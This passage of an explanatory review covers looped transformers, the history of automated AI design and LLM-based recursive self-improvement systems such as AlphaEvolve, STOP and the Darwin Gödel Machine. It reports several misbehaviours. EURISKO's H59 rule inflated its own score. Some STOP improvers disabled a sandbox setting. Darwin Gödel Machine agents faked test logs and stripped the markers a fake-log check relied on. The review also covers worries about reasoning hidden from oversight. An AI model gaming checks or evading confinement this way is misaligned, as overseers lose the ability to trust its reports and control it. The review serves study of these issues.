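| BBH | 71.8% | 68.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 56.1% | 49.4% |
| TriviaQA | 59.0% | 51.0% |

The looped model stored 75% fewer parameters but matched or beat the ordinary one in mathematics and reading comprehension. It did worst on factual questions, which fits Zhu and colleagues' earlier finding that looping doesn't increase how much a model can memorise. Experts probably help because the router can choose different ones on each pass, so a repeated layer doesn't have to do the same calculation each time. When the team forced later passes to reuse the experts chosen on the first, accuracy fell on all six tests they tried. This is the best evidence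 so far that looping can be worthwhile at equal compute, but it comes from a single pair of models, and the ordinary one led on seven of ten tests.

### Looping in released models

Nanbeige 4.2, an open-weight model with three billion parameters, runs its 22 layers twice and was trained on 28 trillion tokens. According to Raschka, its developers found that two passes were the best compromise, since more passes brought hardly any gain and made training much slower. They also found that the model kept about 75% of a standard architecture's token efficiency, so it presumably needed about a third more text to reach the same quality.

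The best-known case is much less well documented. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, that the model uses recurrent depth. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues objected to the coverage. According to Fortune's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…* (Kahn, 2026), they replied that OpenAI had limited its use of the looped architecture to keep the model's reasoning legible. This implies that Astra loops some of its layers. However, Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* reports that OpenAI disputes The Information's account, without specifying which parts.

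Pachocki said that the depth of the calculation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, which introduces and translates a long article by Raschka. This rough bound rules out a depth like the 132 layer applications of the model by Geiping and colleagues only if GPT-4 has fewer than 66 layers, and OpenAI has never published GPT-4's layer count. By mid-September, OpenAI also had not said which layers of Astra repeat, how many times they run or whether the count varies between tokens. Pachocki promised more details later.

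No public ablation compares Astra with a version trained without loops, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of its capability comes from looping. Its benchmark scores are therefore not evidence for looping. Raschka calls looping a tiny architectural tweak and thinks The Information may have misunderstood it or meant something else. Kahn writes that studies have shown looped transformers matching standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. The iso-depth results contradict this as a general claim. Kahn's range is closer to the savings in stored parameters, which were about 40% to 75% in the comparisons at equal depth.

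Other laboratories may also adopt the technique. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish summary of TechCrunch's coverage, repeats a claim by The Information that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed it too, though such discussions may not lead to its use in a released model.

### Legibility as a limit on looping

Concerns about oversight could limit looping before computing costs do. Companies read a reasoning model's chain of thought to check for unwanted behaviour. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains that developers introduced this text to make models more capable, and that its value for safety was a by-product. Extra loops add computation that never appears in the text. Critics such as Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, worry less about Astra itself than about a race towards models whose reasoning people can't read. Raschka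 answers that making an ordinary model larger also adds computation that doesn't appear in the text. His comparison holds for looped and ordinary models of equal depth, but looping lets developers add depth without storing more weights. They currently have little commercial reason to add much, since the gains from each further loop shrink quickly while the computation it needs stays the same. Raschka also sees no evidence that looping explains why Astra writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes and needs less text to correct them, and OpenAI says it did not intend the change.

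## Machines that design learning systems, 1965 to 2021

In every looped network described so far, people chose which layers to loop, how many passes to run and how to keep the state stable. With recursion in research, a machine would make such choices. Programmers have been trying to automate them since the 1970s, and the argument that the process could accelerate uncontrollably is older.

### Good's argument

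Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected the first such machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", and expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones. The best-known passage appears in MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, a guide from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its argument has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
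2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, so there would be an intelligence explosion.

The first step is a definition, the second is hard to dispute, and the third follows from them. The fourth depends on an unstated premise, that each gain in design ability makes the next gain large and quick enough to keep the series growing. That premise is empirical, because the gains could instead shrink until progress levels off. Whether anyone can build the first ultraintelligent machine is also an empirical question.

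A machine that is skilled at designing learning systems might be enough for a loop, even if it doesn't beat people at everything. The programs below tested this more modest idea.

### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat's 1976 program AM started with set theory concepts and 243 heuristics, which were rules of thumb for altering concepts and judging the results. Under one rule, AM defined a new concept whenever some, but not all, examples of one concept were also examples of another. Haase (1987) explains in *Discovery Systems* that this rule led AM to prime numbers, because some factorisations were pairs.

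AM's progress then slowed. In *EURISKO*, published in 1983, Lenat traced its early success to the programming language Lisp, in which a small change to a short mathematical definition often gives another meaningful definition. As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, the same changes mostly produced junk. AM needed new heuristics for its new concepts but had no way to find them.

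Lenat built EURISKO to fix this. It stored heuristics in the same format as any other concept, so heuristics could modify heuristics. At first the results were terrible, because each rule consisted of large blocks of code, some over a page long. Over six years Lenat split the rules into many small, labelled parts. The average block shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the program began to produce valid rules.

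In one run, EURISKO generalised a successful heuristic by replacing AND with OR in its test for relevance. The new test passed more often, but the heuristic was not relevant in any of the extra cases. EURISKO deleted the new version and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. After trials, it kept the rule against replacing AND with OR in such tests, along with a variant of another rule.

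EURISKO's most famous success was in a fleet-design tournament for the science-fiction game Traveller. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand, and EURISKO used 1,300 hours of computing time to simulate battles and turn the differences between winning and losing fleets into design rules. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships. EURISKO's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured, and it won the 1981 national tournament. The organisers changed the rules, and a redesigned fleet won again in 1982.

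Each morning, Lenat deleted any of EURISKO's rules he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He credited himself with 60% of the win and the program with 40%, and acknowledged that it had mostly found loopholes. One rule of the game cut a damaged ship's crew to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO put 101 people on ships that needed 99. The first hit left 100, which was still enough.

EURISKO did worse at modifying itself than at designing fleets. Lenat had let it change its own control code so that it could improve the code, but this always led to bugs. One new heuristic, H59, quickly rose to almost the highest possible worth because it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers of other rules' valuable conjectures. Since rules could edit any safeguard Lenat wrote, he had to set aside a small part of the code that the rules could not edit. This is an early case of what researchers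 now call reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing the intended work.

EURISKO considered a thousand new concepts in set theory and number theory in about 500 hours and found 200 interesting ones. Eleven were valuable heuristics, but none was both powerful and specific to those fields. Lenat suspected that mathematicians had left little to find, or that he had organised the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

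Haase, who partly rebuilt AM and EURISKO at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed more generally that a discovery program stops when its new concepts can't serve as inputs to the process that made them. One AM heuristic took a major step by producing something equivalent to the whole numbers, but it couldn't use the result as input and never ran again. Lenat (1989), in *When Will Machines Learn?*, attributed the problem to a lack of knowledge instead. He argued that learning happens at the edge of what a learner already knows, and that EURISKO had only a tiny fraction of a six-year-old's knowledge. He turned to Cyc, a vast hand-built store of common knowledge. He joked that machines would start to learn mostly by themselves on 1 September 1994, but Cyc's staff were still adding knowledge by hand long after that date.

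The two explanations are compatible, but for decades outsiders couldn't test either on the original program because Lenat kept its code private. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, the programmer White_Flame describes finding the code in a Stanford archive in November 2023, after Lenat's death. Another enthusiast has since got EURISKO running with almost no changes.

### The Gödel machine

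EURISKO changed itself first, and the bugs came to light only afterwards. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber, co-inventor of the LSTM, instead proposed a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows about its environment, and a utility function u, such as the total reward it can expect over its remaining life. The searcher generates pairs consisting of a candidate rewrite and a proof. It carries out the rewrite when it has proved a theorem of the form

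u(switch now) > u(keep the present code)

The right-hand side covers everything the present code might do later, including finding a better rewrite. A proof therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting, so the machine can't get stuck by accepting a small improvement that rules out a larger one. The rewrite may also replace the proof searcher. In Schmidhuber's example of an easy case, a change doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines, and the machine can prove that the change is worth the brief time needed to make it without calculating its expected reward.

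Most useful changes to a learning system can't be proved useful in advance. Nobody can prove from axioms that a different arrangement of layers will recognise next year's photographs better, so researchers try it and measure the result. A Gödel machine has to ignore any change it can't prove is an improvement, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time. Schmidhuber replied that people can't do much either if no proof exists, but people routinely adopt unproven improvements on experimental evidence. His framework allows axioms about probabilities, though someone must still supply axioms that describe the environment well enough to support a proof.

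Even where a proof exists, finding it may take too long. The initial searcher tries short proof-generating programs first and gives each a share of time that halves with each extra bit of length. A 50-bit program gets about one part in 10¹⁵ of the time, so if it needs one second to write its proof, the search could take tens of millions of years. Schmidhuber's optimality result for the search leaves out this factor because it doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem. The machine could in principle rewrite its searcher to reduce the delay, but only after it finds a first proof. The design remained theoretical, and the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 replaced proof with testing.

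### A recurrent network that designs networks

In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google automated a much narrower task, choosing the layers of an image classifier. Their method, neural architecture search, used a small recurrent neural network (an LSTM), called the controller, to generate a design as a sequence of choices. For each layer, the controller selected the height, width and number of filters (small grids of weights that slide across the image), then which earlier layers to connect. Each choice became the input for the next.

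A separate program built the network, trained it for 50 passes through the data and measured its accuracy on 5,000 images held back from training. The reward R was the cube of the best accuracy in the last five passes, which exaggerates differences between good designs. Nobody can differentiate accuracy with respect to a choice such as "five pixels wide", so Zoph and Le used a policy gradient, which needs only the reward:

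change in θ ∝ (R − b) × Σ ∇ log P(choice)

Here θ stands for the controller's weights, b is a running average of earlier results, and the sum covers every choice in the design. The update makes all of a design's choices more likely if the design does better than b, and less likely if it does worse.

Suppose the controller gives filter widths of 1, 3, 5 and 7 a probability of 25% each and picks 5. The network reaches 90% accuracy, so R = 0.9³ = 0.729. If b is 0.65 and a step size of one is applied directly to the scores behind those probabilities, the chance of choosing 5 next time rises from 25% to about 26.5%. Every other choice in the design gets the same credit, whether or not it helped. Separating the useful choices from the rest takes many samples, and each sample requires training a network.

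The search trained 12,800 designs, 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). Zoph's next paper gave the duration as 28 days, which works out to 22,400 GPU-days. With further tuning and more filters, the best design had a test error of 3.65% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. That was slightly better than a comparable human design at 3.74%, but the best human design in the original paper's table had 3.46%.

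Zoph and Le also had the controller design a replacement for the LSTM cell. On the Penn Treebank, a standard dataset for language models, the new cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, which was 3.6 lower than the previous best. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step. A recurrent network had designed a better recurrent network, but this did not start a loop of self-improvement, because the controller remained an LSTM. Using the new cell in the controller would not necessarily have helped, since a cell that predicts newspaper text better may not design networks better.

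### Sharing weights and searching by gradient

Architecture search used most of its computation to train every network from scratch, and then discarded the weights. In 2017 Zoph and colleagues reduced the search to a small module, or cell, and people then stacked copies of it in a fixed pattern. The search for this design, NASNet, took about 2,000 GPU-days.

In 2018 Hieu Pham and colleagues introduced ENAS, a method that reuses trained weights across designs instead of discarding them. It keeps one large network that contains every candidate operation, and each design is a path through it. Designs that use the same filter in the same place share its weights, so the controller can score a new design without training it first. The search took less than a day on one GPU. But the shared weights are a compromise between many designs, so the design that scores best with them may not be the best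 after training on its own.

DARTS, published the same year by Hanxiao Liu, Karen Simonyan and Yiming Yang, removed the controller. At each connection in the cell, it runs all the candidate operations and adds up their outputs, multiplied by learned weights. If the weights are 0.5 for a filter, 0.3 for pooling and 0.2 for passing the input through unchanged, the output is half the filter's result plus smaller shares of the other two. The output changes smoothly with the weights, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust them. DARTS alternates between updating the network's parameters on training images and the mixing weights on validation images. It then keeps the operations with the largest weights and retrains the resulting network from scratch. That network may perform poorly even if the mixture worked well, because the operations it keeps may not work well without the others.

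### The random-search test

Good scores and falling computing requirements did not show that the search algorithms were choosing well. Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar tested this in 2019 by picking designs at random from the search spaces that DARTS used. In one version, they stopped training poor designs early. In the other, they trained shared weights on random designs, then used those weights to choose among further random designs.

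Random search with early stopping did at least as well as ENAS on the Penn Treebank and roughly matched it on CIFAR-10. With shared weights, random search reached a perplexity of 55.5 on the Penn Treebank, slightly better than DARTS at 55.7, and came close to it on CIFAR-10:

| Search method | Search cost in GPU-days | CIFAR-10 test error |
|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le, 2016 | 22,400 | 3.65% |
| NASNet, 2017 | about 2,000 | 2.65% |
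| ENAS, 2018 | about 0.5 | 2.89% |
| DARTS, 2018 | about 4 | 2.76% |
| Random search with shared weights, 2019 | a few | 2.85% |

The last four methods searched for a cell and trained the final network with randomly masked images. Masking lowers the error by itself, so their lead over the first row isn't due to search alone.

Random search did well because people had already done much of the design work. They had chosen a short list of operations known to be useful, the number of connections in a cell and how the cells were stacked. Few designs in such a space are bad, so a more sophisticated search can improve little on a random one. That same year, Kaicheng Yu and colleagues also found that leading methods did about as well on average as a random policy, and that weight sharing distorted the ranking of designs.

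Automated search can still be useful despite this result. Random search is itself automated, and Zoph and Le's controller had clearly beaten it in the larger search space of their 2016 text experiments. In 2021 David So and colleagues at Google ran a broader search for better language models, evolving variations on the transformer from low-level operations. At 1.9 billion parameters, the improved model, Primer, matched an ordinary transformer with about a third of the compute. Most of the benefit came from two small changes: squaring the output of one activation function and adding a short filter to attention. This was a gain in algorithmic efficiency, but So and colleagues still had to define the next search themselves.

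### Searching for the learning algorithm

Architecture search does not change the training method, but AutoML-Zero, by Esteban Real and colleagues at Google in 2020, searched for the whole algorithm. Each candidate was a program with three parts, one to set up its memory, one to make a prediction and one to learn from an example. Evolution filled these initially empty parts by adding, deleting or changing instructions from a list of 65 basic mathematical operations, then copying the programs that scored best on small tasks.

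The search rediscovered linear regression and a two-layer neural network trained by backpropagation without being given either. On a simplified two-class image task, its best program averaged 84.1% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer network. The search had added known refinements to the program, such as averaging the weights over time and adding noise to the inputs.

Here the search algorithm did matter, because working programs are so rare that evolution easily beat random search. But the search had so much freedom that it had to test enormous numbers of programs, so each test had to be tiny. It ended with methods researchers had known for years.

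Learned optimizers replace a different part of training, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues at DeepMind trained an LSTM to do this in 2016. It receives the gradient for one parameter, stores information about earlier gradients in its hidden state and outputs the change to make. The same small LSTM handles every parameter separately. To train it, the team ran it for 100 steps on a sample problem, added up the errors at each step and adjusted the LSTM's weights to reduce the total.

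The LSTM beat the standard optimizers on problems like those it was trained on. It also worked on a network twice as wide, but failed when the team switched the network to another common activation function. In 2020, Luke Metz and colleagues at Google improved generalisation by training on thousands of tasks, which took much more compute.

In 2021 Metz and colleagues came closer to a real loop than any of the searches above. They started with a population of randomly initialized learned optimizers and used them to train each other, without any hand-designed optimizer. Progress was slow at first, then sped up as better optimizers made training more effective. But people had chosen the tasks, the selection procedure and the optimizer network's architecture. Only the network's weights could change, so improvement could go no further than the best update rule that the network could represent.

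### Chip placement

In June 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that reinforcement learning could arrange the parts of a computer chip. Their system, later named AlphaChip, places large blocks, mostly memory, on a grid one at a time. A standard method then fills in the smaller components. The reward depends on estimates of wire length, congestion and density, because running the full design software after every attempt would take too long. The team trained the network on earlier chip blocks so that it could lay out a new one in under six hours. They reported that its layouts matched or beat those of human experts, who might need months.

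Google used the method on its own AI processors, so a learning system helped design hardware that would train later learning systems. Researchers dispute whether the method beats the alternatives. In 2022 Satrajit Chatterjee and others who had worked at Google argued that the paper's baselines were weak. In 2023 Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego rebuilt the parts of the method that Google had not released. In their tests, simulated annealing, a decades-old method of random trial and adjustment, usually gave better results, as did a commercial tool.

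Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that this was not a test of their method. They said the San Diego team had skipped the training on earlier blocks, used far less computing power, stopped before the network had finished learning and tested it on older types of chip. *Nature* attached an editor's note in 2023, then published an addendum in 2024 and let the paper stand.

Skipping the earlier training is a serious flaw in a test of a system designed to learn from experience. But Google hasn't published the processor designs behind its main comparison, so outsiders can't repeat that comparison. Google's continued use of AlphaChip is good evidence that it produces usable layouts, but doesn't establish that it beats a well-tuned conventional tool.

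### Why no loop took off

Good's missing premise requires that a better product make the next search better. In most of these systems, that link was absent or very weak. A more accurate image classifier doesn't help an LSTM choose filters. Faster chips do help, since the next placement run can try more layouts, but the effect fades. Suppose a better layout makes a chip 5% faster, and the extra layouts tried on that chip improve the next one by 0.1%. If returns keep falling at that rate, the gain after that is 0.002%, and the total gain is little more than the original 5%.

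The objectives were also fixed. Validation accuracy, perplexity and wire length each measure one component, and none measures whether a change makes future research easier. EURISKO and the self-trained optimizers did change the searcher itself, but EURISKO depended on Lenat to remove its bad rules and stop it inflating its own scores, and the optimizers were limited to one kind of update rule. When a search ended, people had to pick the next problem, define a new space of designs and decide how to score them.

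Language models changed this arrangement because a model that writes code can propose changes outside a fixed list of operations. In systems such as AlphaEvolve (2025), the model is part of the system that runs the search, so a better model can improve the search.

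## Language models that improve algorithms, agents and training data, 2022 to 2026

AutoML-Zero edited programs at random, and nearly all random edits break a program. A language model trained on a large body of code proposes edits that usually run and often apply a known technique, though programmers still have to state the goal and write a test. In 2022, Joel Lehman and colleagues at OpenAI compared the two kinds of edits by planting bugs in small programs. With more bugs, random edits soon stopped repairing the programs, while the success rate of a model trained on programmers' past code changes fell much more slowly.

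FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in December 2023, put a language model inside an evolutionary search. One task was to find the largest possible cap set, a set of grid points with no three in a line. People wrote a program that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't complete a line. The model rewrote only the short function that assigns the priorities. The search needed around a million proposals to find a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496.

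### AlphaEvolve

In May 2025 Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, which can change whole files of several hundred lines in any programming language. It works like this:

1. A person marks the parts of a program that may change and writes an evaluator, a piece of code that runs the program and returns one or more scores.
2. A database stores every program tried so far with its scores. It keeps several separate populations, so that one early success doesn't crowd out other approaches.
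3. The system picks a parent program and a few other good ones, and puts their code and scores into a prompt.
4. A Gemini model writes an edit, consisting of lines to find and lines to put in their place. A small, fast model supplies many of the proposals and a larger one supplies fewer but better ones.
5. The evaluator runs the edited program on easy tests first and drops it if it fails.
6. The database stores the new program with its scores, and the cycle starts again.

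The model's proposals are better than FunSearch's, so testing thousands of them can be enough, and each test can take hours on specialised chips. The search procedure also matters. On two mathematical tasks, results got worse when the team removed the evolving database, the background information in the prompt or the larger model. In architecture search, by contrast, random choice had done about as well as the sophisticated methods.

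Google reported these gains:

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Kernel for matrix multiplication in Gemini's training | 23% faster on average, 1% less total training time |
| Kernel for attention | 32% faster in one configuration |
| Placing jobs on data-centre machines | 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources recovered |
| Multiplying two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers | 48 multiplications, compared with 49 by Strassen's 1969 method |

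A kernel is a low-level routine that runs on a chip. The data-centre gain came from a short formula that decides which machine gets which job. If a machine has eight free processor cores but no free memory, it can't accept another job, so the cores sit idle. The new formula leaves fewer machines in that state. Anyone can check the 48-multiplication method by working through the algebra, but only Google can measure the other three results.

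Amdahl's law again explains the gap between the 23% kernel speedup and the 1% cut in training time. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 81% of its former time. If this 19% saving cut the whole training time by 1%, the kernel had accounted for about 5% of training. On a 90-day run, the saving is about 22 hours, which is worth a lot of money on a large training budget but hardly changes the date of the next model. Even a kernel that took no time at all would save less than five days, and halving the length of the run would take 69 successive savings of 1%.

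AlphaEvolve created a feedback loop in which Gemini models proposed edits that shortened Gemini's own training. Novikov and colleagues described the gains as moderate and estimated that each cycle takes months.

### STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve's own search code stayed the same while it improved other programs. In October 2023 Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford and Microsoft had already tried applying such a search to itself. Their Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) starts with a short program, the improver, which asks a language model for better versions of some code and returns the version that scores highest. The improver then works on its own source code:

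I_t = I_(t−1)(û, I_(t−1))

Here I_t is the improver after t rounds, and û is the average score of its improved solutions to a set of tasks. With GPT-4, the improver rewrote itself into versions of known search methods, including beam search and genetic algorithms. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) note in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* that the rewritten improver helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, so the loop apparently needs a sufficiently capable model. Zelikman and colleagues did not call STOP full recursive self-improvement, because the language model's weights never changed. They also found that well under 1% of the generated improvers switched off a setting meant to confine their code.

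The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues published in May 2025, extends this to a complete coding agent. It starts with a simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. A language model analyses the parent's failures and suggests a change, which the parent makes to its own code. The system then tests the resulting child on programming tasks. Any child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

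After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a set of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. It had added better tools for viewing and editing files, and had started making several attempts at each bug and choosing among them. The improvement also held with a different underlying model. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19.0% and the best one 59.5%.

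The team switched off one part of the system at a time. When the first agent made all the edits, so that the agents being edited could improve but the editor could not, the best score was about 39%. When the system kept only the latest agent instead of an archive, the best score was about 23%. The archive therefore accounted for most of the gain. It helped because some ancestors of the best agent had scored worse than their own parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

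One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. The 50.0% score is also somewhat inflated, because the system selected agents using the same tasks. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to select it, but 30.7% on the whole benchmark.

Some of the system's agents also cheated, much as EURISKO's rule H59 had when it credited itself with other rules' discoveries. They wrote fake logs of software tests they had never run. When the team added a check for fake logs to the scoring, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the check relied on.

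### A research agent that rewrites its harness

Skill at fixing software bugs is an indirect measure of skill at improving an AI agent. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, a September 2026 paper from the start-up Weco AI, describes AIDE², a system that selects agents by how well they do AI research tasks. In its inner loop, a research agent gets a fixed dollar budget and tries to improve a piece of code, such as a training script, using scores it can see. In its outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent. The system grades each rewrite on test data hidden from the research agent and keeps it only if it beats the best grade so far.

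Everything that changed was in the harness, the code around a language model that controls what it tries, what it remembers and how it checks its work. The models stayed the same throughout, with Claude Opus 4.7 in the outer loop and Gemini 3 Flash in the inner one. People chose the tasks, the budgets and the rule for accepting a rewrite. The main run lasted eight days without human intervention and accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites:

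| Agent | Grade on the tasks used for selection | Reward hacking on a separate task |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.703 | 55% |
| Agent after the seventh accepted rewrite | 0.778 | 32% |
| Weco's own product, built by people over two years | 0.749 | 39% |

Seven accepted rewrites are weaker evidence than they appear. Chen and colleagues calculate that if 99 proposals are all as good as the original, a loop like this should still accept about four on average, because noise in the grades sometimes produces a record score. Two further runs of AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites. By the same calculation, noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 would be enough to produce the whole rise from 0.703 to 0.778. The calculation assumes that the errors in the grades are independent, which is only roughly true of a real loop.

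Better evidence comes from four benchmarks that played no part in the selection. The final agent matched or beat Weco's product on all of them, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the selection set. This was partly because it used shorter prompts. The first agent put its entire work history into every prompt, while the final one used a short summary, which made the typical prompt between 7 and about 50 times shorter and let the agent try more ideas where the budget was the limit. The final agent also divided its attempts among five styles of solution, from cautious edits to complete rewrites, and restarted from its best solution in a new style every five steps.

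To test for reward hacking, the researchers had an agent speed up a kernel on an isolated speed test, then put the kernel into real training programs to see whether the gain survived. The share of failures fell over the run, though the selection process did not reward this. One accepted change added a rule meant to guard against lucky scores, but when the researchers replayed it on later runs, they found that it had never altered a choice.

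Weco also tested whether the improved research agent was better at improving other agents, by running the outer loop with either the agent from step 47 or Weco's own product. Each started from the same research agent and did three runs of 50 steps. The average final grade was 0.780 with the step-47 agent and 0.782 with the product. The step-47 agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the product, but Weco considered the result inconclusive because each had only three runs. AIDE² had produced a better research agent at a fixed budget, but there was no evidence that this agent would speed up the next round of improvement.

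### A better product or a better improver

Chen and colleagues, from two American universities, looked for this distinction in 114 studies of self-improving systems published up to 17 October 2026. Of these, 90 described their own system as recursive self-improvement. The audit recorded how each one had tested its claims:

| Test | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Final system tested on tasks never used to select it | 54 of 90 |
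| Whole loop run at least twice, with results tested outside the loop | 20 of 90 |
| Some comparison involving the improver, among studies claiming a better one | 23 of 26 |
| Old and new improver compared from the same start with the same budget | 4 of 26 |

Rising scores can't establish that the improver has got better, because the system it works on changes at the same time. Suppose any improver would add 0.1 to agent A's score and 0.8 to agent B's, since B has obvious faults. If the old improver works on A and the new one on B, the new one appears eight times as good, although the two are identical. A better improver can also look worse if the agent it works on has little left to fix. A swap test avoids both errors by giving the old and new improvers the same agent and the same budget. Weco's comparison was a swap test, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a fixed improver wasn't,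 because its two runs soon contained different agents.

Of the four studies in the last row, STOP had mixed results, and the new improver did better than the original in the other three. In MetaRSI, one of those three, the original improver added 4.9 points to a system and the updated one added 7.2. This is evidence that an improver can get better, though it covers only one step. Showing that the gains compound would require a series of swap tests in which the new improver's advantage keeps growing.

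Even the systems that these loops produce can improve less on other tasks than on the loop's own tests. In one robotics study, a system accepted a series of changes over 123 rounds that had all passed its tests, but the robot never completed the target task. A descendant of the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score from 50.8% to 93.2% on the tasks it evolved on, but gained only 10 and 13 points on two other benchmarks.

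The audit has weaknesses. An AI assistant did the first round of classification, and when a third reader settled 177 disagreements between it and a human coder, the reader sided with the human in 174. The studies looked worse in the random sample that people checked, where 45% tested on unused tasks and 14% repeated the loop. The swap-test count is more reliable because a second coder classified those comparisons independently. Chen and colleagues also searched only for papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement", and most of the papers they found were less than two months old.

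### Models as graders and teachers

A model can also improve its successors by producing the data they learn from. In December 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles. It then judges which of two answers follows the principles better, and these judgements replace human ratings of harmlessness in reinforcement learning. In 2023 Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google trained one summariser on AI ratings and another on human ratings. Readers preferred the first to a model trained only on example summaries 71% of the time, and preferred the second to that same model 73% of the time. AI ratings were almost as good as human ratings on this task and much cheaper.

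In January 2024 Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University had a model act as its own grader. Their self-rewarding model, based on Llama 2, wrote several answers to each question, scored them from 0 to 5, and trained on pairs of its best and worst answers:

| Version | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 characters |
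| Second | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 characters |
| Third | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 characters |

The model got better at grading answers as well as writing them, so part of the system doing the improving had itself improved. But its grading improved less with each round. Its answers also more than doubled in length, and another language model decided which answers won. Such judges tend to favour long answers.

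A grader that trains on its own judgments can also come to accept more wrong answers. Chen and colleagues cite a self-play experiment in which the share of answers that a model's own judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers, so replacing the judge would not have solved the problem.

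Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, has more dependable results. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions that its R1 model had written and that had passed a filter. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1 and 47.0% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning. Distillation spreads existing capabilities quickly and cheaply rather than creating new ones.

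### Training on unfiltered output

If each generation of models trains on whatever the previous one wrote, quality falls. To see why in a simple case, suppose a program draws 100 numbers from a bell curve, fits a new bell curve to them, draws 100 numbers from that one, and so on. A sample tends to miss the rarest values, and the standard fitting formula makes each new curve's variance 1% smaller on average. After 100 generations, the unusual values have disappeared and the expected variance is 37% of the original.

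Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported the same effect in language models in *Nature* in 2024 and called it model collapse. They trained a small model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on the first one's output, and so on. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The damage was much smaller when they kept 10% of the original text in each generation's training data.

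Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers keep their old data and add new data to it. They proved that, for a simple linear model, the error grows without limit if each generation's data replace the previous generation's, but stays below about 1.6 times its starting level if the data accumulate. Their experiments with language models showed the same pattern. Model collapse is therefore more a risk of careless data handling than a barrier to using synthetic data in general.

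Filtering helps further, because a filter can add information that the model lacked. Zelikman's earlier method, STaR (2022), had a model write out its reasoning for problems with known answers, then trained it only on the reasoning that led to the right answer. An answer key, a program's test suite or a proof checker can all act as filters. For an essay or a research plan, the only filter may be another model's evaluation.

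### Agents that choose the data

By 2026 agents could design the filter as well. Ding, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs*, gave research agents control over one part of training and fixed everything else. In two of their four tasks, the agents had to choose 384 worked solutions from a pool of 3,840 to train a seven-billion-parameter model. In the others, they designed a reward or an order of practice problems for a much smaller model. The agents read the results of each experiment, recorded what they had learned and decided what to try next. Final testing used benchmarks whose results the agents never saw. The figures are averages over four of these, counting a problem as solved if any of several attempts was right:

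| Task | Simple baseline | One research coordinator | Three coordinators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing mathematics data | 59.7% | 65.6% | 63.7% |
| Choosing programming data | 32.4% | 33.5% | 35.1% |
| Designing a reward | 12.5% | 14.9% | 15.5% |
| Ordering practice problems | 12.5% | 14.0% | 14.4% |

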